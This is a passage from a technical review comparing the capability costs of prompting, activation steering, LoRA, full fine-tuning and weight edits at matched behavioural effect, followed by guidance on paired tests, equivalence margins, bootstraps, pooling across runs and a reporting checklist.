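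Whenever a steering method had a higher concept rating than the tailored prompt, it also had a higher composite loss. This lets us compare steering and prompting at the prompt's own concept rating. If a steering method had a lower loss than the prompt at that rating, a slightly stronger coefficient would beat the prompt on both measures. None of the tested coefficients did, though one between them might. This doesn't show that prompting is better at every concept rating. A-PSR reached higher ratings than the tailored prompt, which had only one setting, so the loss from a more forceful prompt at those ratings is unknown.

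### Near-matched pairs

Yang and colleagues report exact numbers for the concept, relevance and fluency ratings on 50 text concepts, with 20 English instructions each. Several methods in their table have almost the same concept gain. The table includes FLAS, which uses a separate network to move the activations in several small steps.

| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
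|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Tailored prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| 2B | Steering vector (RePS) | 0.919 | 0.479 | 0.169 |
| 2B | LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| 2B | FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| 9B | Fixed prompt | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |

On the 2B model, prompting lost less than a quarter as much relevance as RePS, and LoRA lost less than half as much as FLAS. In both pairs, the method that lost less relevance also had a slightly larger effect, so comparing them at exactly equal effect would probably widen the gap.

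In the 9B pair, by contrast, A-PSR lost much less relevance than the fixed prompt, and the small difference in concept gain is unlikely to explain this. The fixed prompt kept the text more fluent. So a good steering method can beat a fixed prompt on one side effect, even though no steering method beat the tailored prompt overall.

Steering methods also differ a lot from each other. On the 9B model, four of them had similar concept gains, between 1.22 and 1.25, but their relevance losses ranged from 0.326 to 0.910. LoRA is also hard to rank against them. On the same model, its concept gain was only 0.819, and it lost 0.187 in relevance and 0.105 in fluency. A-PSR clearly did better there, gaining 1.410 with almost the same losses, but LoRA did better than FLAS on the smaller model.

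The losses also depend on the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues repeated this test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, HyperSteer, the other method with a separate network, kept its concept gain (0.793 in English and 0.800 in the other languages), but its relevance loss rose from 0.343 to 0.721. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 had larger relevance losses in the other languages. The difference between two methods matched in English may therefore be larger or smaller in the languages users write in.

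### Equal weights and a small fine-tuning sample

An equal-weight average can give very different kinds of damage the same score. A model that loses 22 points on MATH and nothing elsewhere has a composite of 0.02, and so does a model that loses 2 points on every metric. Improvements also cancel losses, so if steering raises a model's compliance with harmful requests by 10 points and lowers its refusal of harmless ones by 10 points, the two changes add up to zero.

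To test whether the result depends on how the metrics are weighted, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, no method beat the tailored prompt on both concept and composite loss in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The advantage of prompting is thus fairly robust, though less so for someone who cares mainly about one or two abilities.

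Reweighting can't make up for missing tests. Five of the eleven metrics come from the probabilities of fixed answers. Only MATH requires the model to reason through a problem in writing, and the composite uses only its easiest level. Raj's steered models lost much more on GSM8K than on multiple-choice tests, so the composite may understate the damage to long solutions.

The results for full fine-tuning need more caution than the rest. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on 20 concepts, while the other methods had 500 for the tests that needed less computing and 50 for those that needed more. In the table of ratings, it has only 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model. If the gain varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 13 has a standard error of 0.14, about twice as large as for 50. The smaller set could also contain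 harder concepts by chance. Comparing all methods on the same concepts would rule that out. Full fine-tuning and LoRA were also each run with only one setting, so the results don't show how much capability would be lost with half the training.

### Weight edits at equal downstream performance

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, match in the opposite direction, holding benchmark performance equal and comparing the behaviour. Their method turns a steering vector into permanent weight changes without any training. For each attention head and each feed-forward neuron, they compute g, the cosine between the steering vector and that component's average output. A component that usually pushes towards the behaviour has a positive g, and one that pushes against it has a negative g. The strength of the edit is

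λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and a, between 0 and 1, controls how many components stay untouched. With ρ = 0.2 and a = 0.5, a component with g = 0.05 gets no edit, one with g = 0.3 gets a strength of 2, and one with g = −0.2 gets −1. Lowering ρ makes the edits stronger, so this is a change to the weights that has a dial from the start.

Sun and colleagues compared the edits with three steering methods, including CAA. They report that, at matched average accuracy on reasoning, coding and question-answering benchmarks, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. Safety here means refusing harmful requests disguised to get past the model's training. They don't show in the main text how they calculated the percentages, so 17.2% could mean percentage points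 of refusal rate or a relative gain.

Part of the edits' advantage over CAA may come from the search, because Sun and colleagues chose among edits with three adjustable settings but kept CAA at one fixed layer. In the safety test, CAA came close to the edits in one of the two models.

The location of the edits suggests why it matters which behaviour is being changed. For safety and truthfulness, most of the edits were to a few attention heads. For reasoning length, they were spread over feed-forward neurons in many layers, and the two methods that steer a single layer barely shortened the reasoning. Bhandari and Wade got a similar result when they tried to shorten replies by steering one layer.

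### Which method loses less, and for what

A well-written prompt is the best-supported way to make a model mention a given concept, at the strength of effect the prompt reaches. The evidence comes from two models in one family, and the task suits prompting because the model only has to follow an instruction to include a topic. For stronger effects, A-PSR is the most promising of the steering methods in SteerScope.

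The evidence doesn't show that either fine-tuning or steering is better in general. LoRA lost less capability than FLAS on one model but did worse than A-PSR on another, and a steering vector and a weight update trained with the same objective were nearly equal. For refusals, truthfulness and shorter reasoning, editing selected components seems to preserve more capability than steering all inputs the same way, but both methods use a steering vector, so this is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

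The comparison remains open for sycophancy, empathy and other conversational habits. A useful experiment would be to train a steering vector and a LoRA for one such habit, with the same objective and examples, and vary m for both. It would also include a few prompts of graded strength, and measure written arithmetic and factual recall at the same three levels of the behaviour for each method.

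## Testing whether two costs differ

Suppose a team finds that, at the same level of a behaviour, steering lowers accuracy by 0.04 and fine-tuning lowers it by 0.02. Repeating the work with different questions and training examples would give somewhat different numbers. To claim that fine-tuning lowers accuracy less, the team must show that chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as 0.02. Claiming that the two methods lower accuracy equally usually takes more data, because the team must show that any true difference is too small to matter.

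### Where the error comes from

| Source of error | What would change in a repetition | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability questions | The problems, and so both accuracy scores | More problems, and the same ones for both methods |
| Behavioural prompts | The measured effect at each strength | More prompts |
| Data that built the intervention | The steering vector or the fine-tuned weights | Several rebuilds from fresh examples |
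| Estimated matched setting | The strength at which the team measures the cost | A target where accuracy falls slowly as the behaviour rises |

An error in the behavioural score moves the matched setting, which in turn moves the cost. For a small error,

error in cost ≈ error in behaviour × (fall in accuracy / rise in behaviour)

The second factor varies widely for method B in the earlier made-up comparison. Between coefficients 1 and 2, the behaviour score rises by 0.20 and accuracy falls by 0.03, a ratio of 0.15, so an error of 0.05 in the behaviour score shifts the measured accuracy loss by about 0.0075. Between coefficients 3 and 4, the behaviour score rises by only 0.05 while accuracy falls by 0.10, a ratio of 2, so the same error shifts the measured loss by about 0.10.

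With 200 replies scored yes or no, the behaviour score has a standard error of roughly 0.03. This adds an error of about 0.005 to the estimated cost on the first stretch and 0.06 on the second. Most of the uncertainty at the higher target comes from the behavioural prompts, so doubling the number of arithmetic problems would still leave the cost there uncertain.

A bootstrap accounts for these sources of error without a formula. One draws a new set of prompts and problems from the existing ones, with replacement, finds the matched setting again, and recalculates the capability loss. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the loss varies. The matched setting has to be found again each time because holding it fixed would leave out the error in estimating it.

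### Why 200 problems are too few

If a model solves 80% of 200 problems, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 0.028. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of problems has a standard error of √2 times that, or 0.04. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.08 to either side, which is far too wide for a margin of 0.03.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives 2.8 standard errors as the smallest difference that a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time. Here that is 11 points, so the team would often miss a true difference of 10 points.

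Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formulas give error bars that are too small when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. This problem applies to some of the studies discussed so far, which use 64 GSM8K problems or ten behavioural prompts.

### What pairing gains

The steered and fine-tuned models should answer the same problems. A problem that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so subtracting their scores problem by problem cancels much of the random variation from the choice of problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data.

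If steering and fine-tuning start from the same model, the untouched model's score also cancels. The difference between the two costs is then just the fine-tuned model's accuracy minus the steered model's accuracy. Let d be the share of problems that exactly one of the two models solves. When their overall scores are about equal, the standard error of the difference is

√(d / n)

where n is the number of problems. With d = 0.10 and n = 200, this is 0.022, compared with 0.04 for separate sets. Without pairing, the same precision would take more than three times as many problems.

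The gain depends on how often the models disagree, and models with similar scores can still disagree often. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared GPTQ and AWQ, two ways of compressing Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits per weight. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, repeated over five runs, their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers were right only with GPTQ and 8.5% only with AWQ. A steered model and a fine-tuned one could easily disagree as often, which would raise the standard error on 200 problems to 0.03.

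Pairing requires saved results for each problem that can be matched across the two methods. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 results per condition but no way to match them between conditions, so its equivalence test had to use the averages of three runs.

Pairing also does not remove the randomness in the model's own answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise of drawing a particular set of questions. Its example is a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. With separate problem sets and one answer per problem, two scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging over many answers per problem, each on its own, lowers this threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points for typical pairs of models.

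Averaging several answers per question helps only if the model samples its answers. Bhandari and Wade always take the most probable token, so rerunning a model on the same problem should give the same answer. Sampling would let them average, but it would also change the conditions under which they measure capability. Averaging would still not be enough at their sample size. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

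If a model answers 30 prompts six times each, treating the 180 answers as independent makes the interval too narrow, because repeated answers to one prompt add less information than answers to new prompts. Kaplan has six paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. The same method applies to behavioural prompts with several sampled replies.

### Why one steering vector and one fine-tune are not enough

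Even a test on thousands of paired problems would compare only one steering vector with one fine-tune. Making them again from a new set of examples might produce a better vector or a worse fine-tune.

Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. He gave both methods the same sample, changed it five times, and repeated this for eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. The gaps between the two methods' scores were small, but so are many of the differences in capability loss between steering methods.

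Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed. Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with the same data and a new seed, and the results agreed within their intervals. In one case, a behavioural score fell by 12.1 points in the original run and 12.4 in the repeat. This is encouraging, but the intervals were several points wide, and three repeats with identical data can't show how much the results would change with new training examples.

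A team can measure the combined noise by comparing a method with itself. Kaplan took two independent samples of answers from each of 40 model versions, so the true difference within each pair was zero. The scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% intervals excluded zero in two cases, as expected by chance. For a matched-effect comparison, the equivalent check is to build two steering vectors from different examples, match each to the target effect, and subtract one capability loss from the other. If the losses from two such vectors often differ by 0.02, a difference of 0.02 between steering and fine-tuning is only weak evidence that the methods differ.

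Both methods should also run on the same machine and software. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, as much as the margin that Bhandari and Wade use.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal cost

If two costs differ by 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.13. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with one method losing 13 points more than the other. A smaller experiment would have a wider interval and be more likely to produce a non-significant result.

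Equivalence testing starts by assuming that the two costs differ by a meaningful amount, then checks whether the data reject that assumption. One first sets an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference in cost that still counts as no practical difference. One then runs two one-sided tests, the first to rule out a difference of −δ or lower and the second to rule out a difference of +δ or higher. The costs can be called equivalent only if both tests succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves 5% on each side.

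Bhandari and Wade set the margin δ at 0.03 and give each result one of three verdicts. A result is Equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin, Meaningfully Worse if the whole interval lies above +0.03, and Inconclusive otherwise. The intervals below are made up.

| 90% interval for the difference in cost | Includes zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.010 to 0.020 | Yes | Equivalent |
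| 0.005 to 0.025 | No | Equivalent |
| −0.020 to 0.090 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 0.010 to 0.060 | No | Inconclusive |
| 0.040 to 0.090 | No | Meaningfully Worse |

As in the second row, a difference can be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, has four such cases among 12 models. The differences between their English and Korean scores were detectable but no larger than 4.8 points, well within a margin of 10 points.

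The margin δ needs a justification, because 10 points would be too wide to be useful for most steering costs. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale by comparing it with the spread of the scores and how closely human raters agree. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. For capability costs, it makes more sense to base δ on how large a difference would change one's choice of method. If steering costs 0.02, another method could cost more than twice as much and still count as equivalent at δ = 0.03.

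Singh gives a formula for how many paired problems an equivalence test needs, assuming that the true difference is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / δ)²

With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.03, this gives 687 problems. Showing equivalence requires both one-sided tests to succeed, and 0.842 gives each an 80% chance. When the true difference is zero, both succeed only about 60% of the time, so the power is about 60%, not the 80% he describes. Reaching 80% power requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the number to about 950. With separate problem sets and an accuracy of 0.80, each set would need about 3,000 problems.

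With 200 paired problems and 10% disagreement, the 90% interval extends 0.037 to either side of the measured difference, so the test can't succeed even if the two measured scores are identical. The number of problems required grows quickly as the true difference approaches the margin.

### How the quantization study combined its runs

For each quantized model, the five runs by Bhandari and Wade give five differences, each the quantized cost minus the 16-bit cost. A positive difference means that steering costs the quantized model more. Each one rests on four scores, two with steering and two without, because the two versions have different starting points. The rest of the analysis has three steps:

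1. Estimate the noise within each run with a bootstrap.
2. Combine the five differences into a weighted average and calculate its 90% interval.
3. Compare the interval with the margin of 0.03, then pool the models in a similar way.

The second step uses a random-effects model, which allows the true difference to vary across runs because each run builds a different steering vector. Each run is weighted by 1 / (v + τ²), where v is the variance from noise within that run and τ² is the variance of the true difference across runs. Noisier runs count for less, but no run dominates when τ² is large.

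Suppose five runs give differences of −0.05, −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.03. The five values have a variance of 0.0010, of which noise within the runs accounts for 0.0009, so τ² is 0.0001. The average is −0.01, with a standard error of √(0.0010 / 5), or 0.014. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, a 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors to either side instead of 1.645. The interval runs from −0.04 to 0.02, which is inconclusive.

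The real results for individual models look much like this example. The table shows the quantized cost minus the 16-bit cost when steering sentiment.

| Model | 8-bit difference (90% interval) | 4-bit difference (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to 0.016) | 0.014 (−0.016 to 0.043) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.012 (−0.039 to 0.063) | 0.012 (−0.055 to 0.079) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to 0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
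| Pooled | −0.010 (−0.026 to 0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to 0.033) |

The result for each model on its own is inconclusive. Qwen's 8-bit interval is 0.055 wide and the margin spans 0.06, so the interval would fit inside the margin only if its centre were almost exactly zero. Bhandari and Wade's power analysis before the experiment showed that a single model had almost no chance of passing, so they planned to pool results across models.

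The pooled 8-bit interval lies within the margin, so the result is labelled Equivalent. The pooled 4-bit result is inconclusive, mainly because the results differ between models. Mistral's cost was much lower at 4 bits, partly because it had less accuracy left to lose, while the other two models had slightly higher costs. I², the share of the variation between models that noise does not explain, was 81%, and under the plan a pooled result could be confirmatory only if I² was below 50%.

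Bhandari and Wade make clear that the pooled results are descriptive and are not the preregistered test. That test requires 12 combinations of four models and three judged behaviours, and they have so far reported three models and one behaviour.

The 8-bit verdict also depends on how one calculates the pooled interval. The published interval matches a calculation with a multiplier of 1.645, which treats the variation between models as known. With only three models, the more cautious multiplier is 2.92, by the same reasoning that gives 2.13 for five runs. Using it would widen the interval to roughly −0.04 to 0.02 and change the verdict to Inconclusive. The data therefore suggest, but do not establish, that 8-bit storage makes little difference to how much capability is lost by steering sentiment.

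Researchers can easily overlook that a sample is too small for a test to reach its significance threshold. Luo and colleagues first compared their steering vector with 100 random directions from each of three families. After correction for the three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or 0.03, which was above their threshold of 0.01, so they used 320 directions per family instead. They also describe one failed test with unknown power as "a failure to establish, not evidence of absence", and the same applies to an inconclusive cost difference.

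Comparing steering with fine-tuning in this way would require drawing new examples for each run and rebuilding both interventions from them. Pooling results across several models would then give a more precise average difference. Each model's results would still matter, because steering could reduce capability less than fine-tuning in one model and more in another, and the average would hide this.

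### Choosing on one dataset and confirming on another

Choosing the target level or the version of a method with the smallest measured capability loss tends to understate the true loss. Suppose a team tries ten layers for its steering vector. Each layer truly loses 4 points of accuracy, and each measurement has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured losses will average about 0.6 points. On fresh problems, the chosen layer's measured loss will average 4 points. A fine-tune that the team ran only once would not get this advantage.

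The same happens when researchers select an effect because it is large. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found a drop of about 18 points in one of them and chose it for further study. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. The first estimate was uncertain enough that the two figures are compatible, but an effect selected for its size is usually smaller when measured again.

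Raj guards against this by testing his chosen settings on new questions. A setting passes only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its behavioural gain is above zero and it again meets the capability budget, by the same pessimistic estimate, on all three protected benchmarks. He uses 1,500 new questions for MMLU, 1,172 for ARC-Challenge and 1,500 for HellaSwag.

| Capability budget | Nonzero settings | Kept a clear behavioural gain | Stayed within the budget | Survived both tests |
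|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

At 1 point, every setting that failed did so on capability. Raj points out that the strict bounds may explain part of this, and a rough calculation suggests they could explain all of it.

A setting with no true effect on accuracy might still change whether 3% of the answers are right, equally often in each direction. On 1,500 questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy would then be 0.45 points. A one-sided 95% bound lies 0.74 points below the measured change, so the setting passes only if measured accuracy falls by less than 0.26 points. This happens about 72% of the time, or about 63% of the time on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge. If the three benchmarks are independent, the setting passes all three only about a third of the time,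 close to the 37.5% that survived. If the bound is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, the chance falls below 20%.

At a budget of 3 points, the same harmless setting would pass almost every time, so the strict bounds explain fewer of the failures. Eleven of the 55 settings exceeded the budget, and some of them probably do real damage, although stronger settings also change more answers and have wider bounds.

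The 1-point result shows that about 1,500 questions per benchmark are too few to confirm such a small budget reliably, so many of the 15 settings that failed may lose no more than a point. Comparing the average measured loss on the old and new questions would help separate the two explanations, because an average loss doesn't include the penalty for uncertainty.

The safest way to run a matched-effect comparison is to use three separate datasets: one to build the steering vector and train the fine-tuned model, one to choose the layers and matched settings, and one to measure the final effect and capability loss. Nobody should change a setting after seeing results from the third dataset. Both methods should also get a similar amount of tuning on the second.

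Testing many outcomes creates the same risk. Seven capability probes at three effect levels make 21 comparisons, and about one will look significant at the 5% level even if the two methods reduce capability equally. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this across every comparison, not only those a team chooses to report. It also handles clustered questions and estimates how many items a test needs.

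### A reporting checklist

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and none released the individual results for the tasks behind the claim, so readers couldn't check them. A report on the cost of steering and fine-tuning should contain at least the following:

- **Decisions made in advance:** the behavioural measure, the target levels, the margin δ with its reason, and the date of each later change. Bhandari and Wade publish such a dated list.
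- **The match:** each method's setting, its behavioural score on fresh prompts, and its share of failed replies.
- **The scores behind the cost:** accuracy before and after each intervention, along with the token limit, the treatment of unfinished answers and the parser. In one test by Singh, a different rule for extracting answers raised a GSM8K score from 0.232 to 0.566 without any change in the model's text.
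- **The difference in cost:** the paired estimate, a 95% interval for judging whether there is a difference, and a 90% interval for judging equivalence.
- **Disagreement:** the share of problems that only the first method gets right, and the share that only the second gets right.
- **Sensitivity to the match:** how much each cost changes if the behavioural score is off by 0.05.
- **Sample sizes:** the number of problems, prompts and independent rebuilds, next to the number of problems that the margin requires.
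- **Separate results:** the difference for each model, behaviour and target level, placed before any pooled figure.
- **Selection:** the data used for choosing and for testing, and how many settings the team tried for each method.
- **Failures:** every failed or abandoned run, and every level that a method didn't reach.
- **Individual results:** the outcome for each problem under each method, with a shared identifier so that others can pair them.
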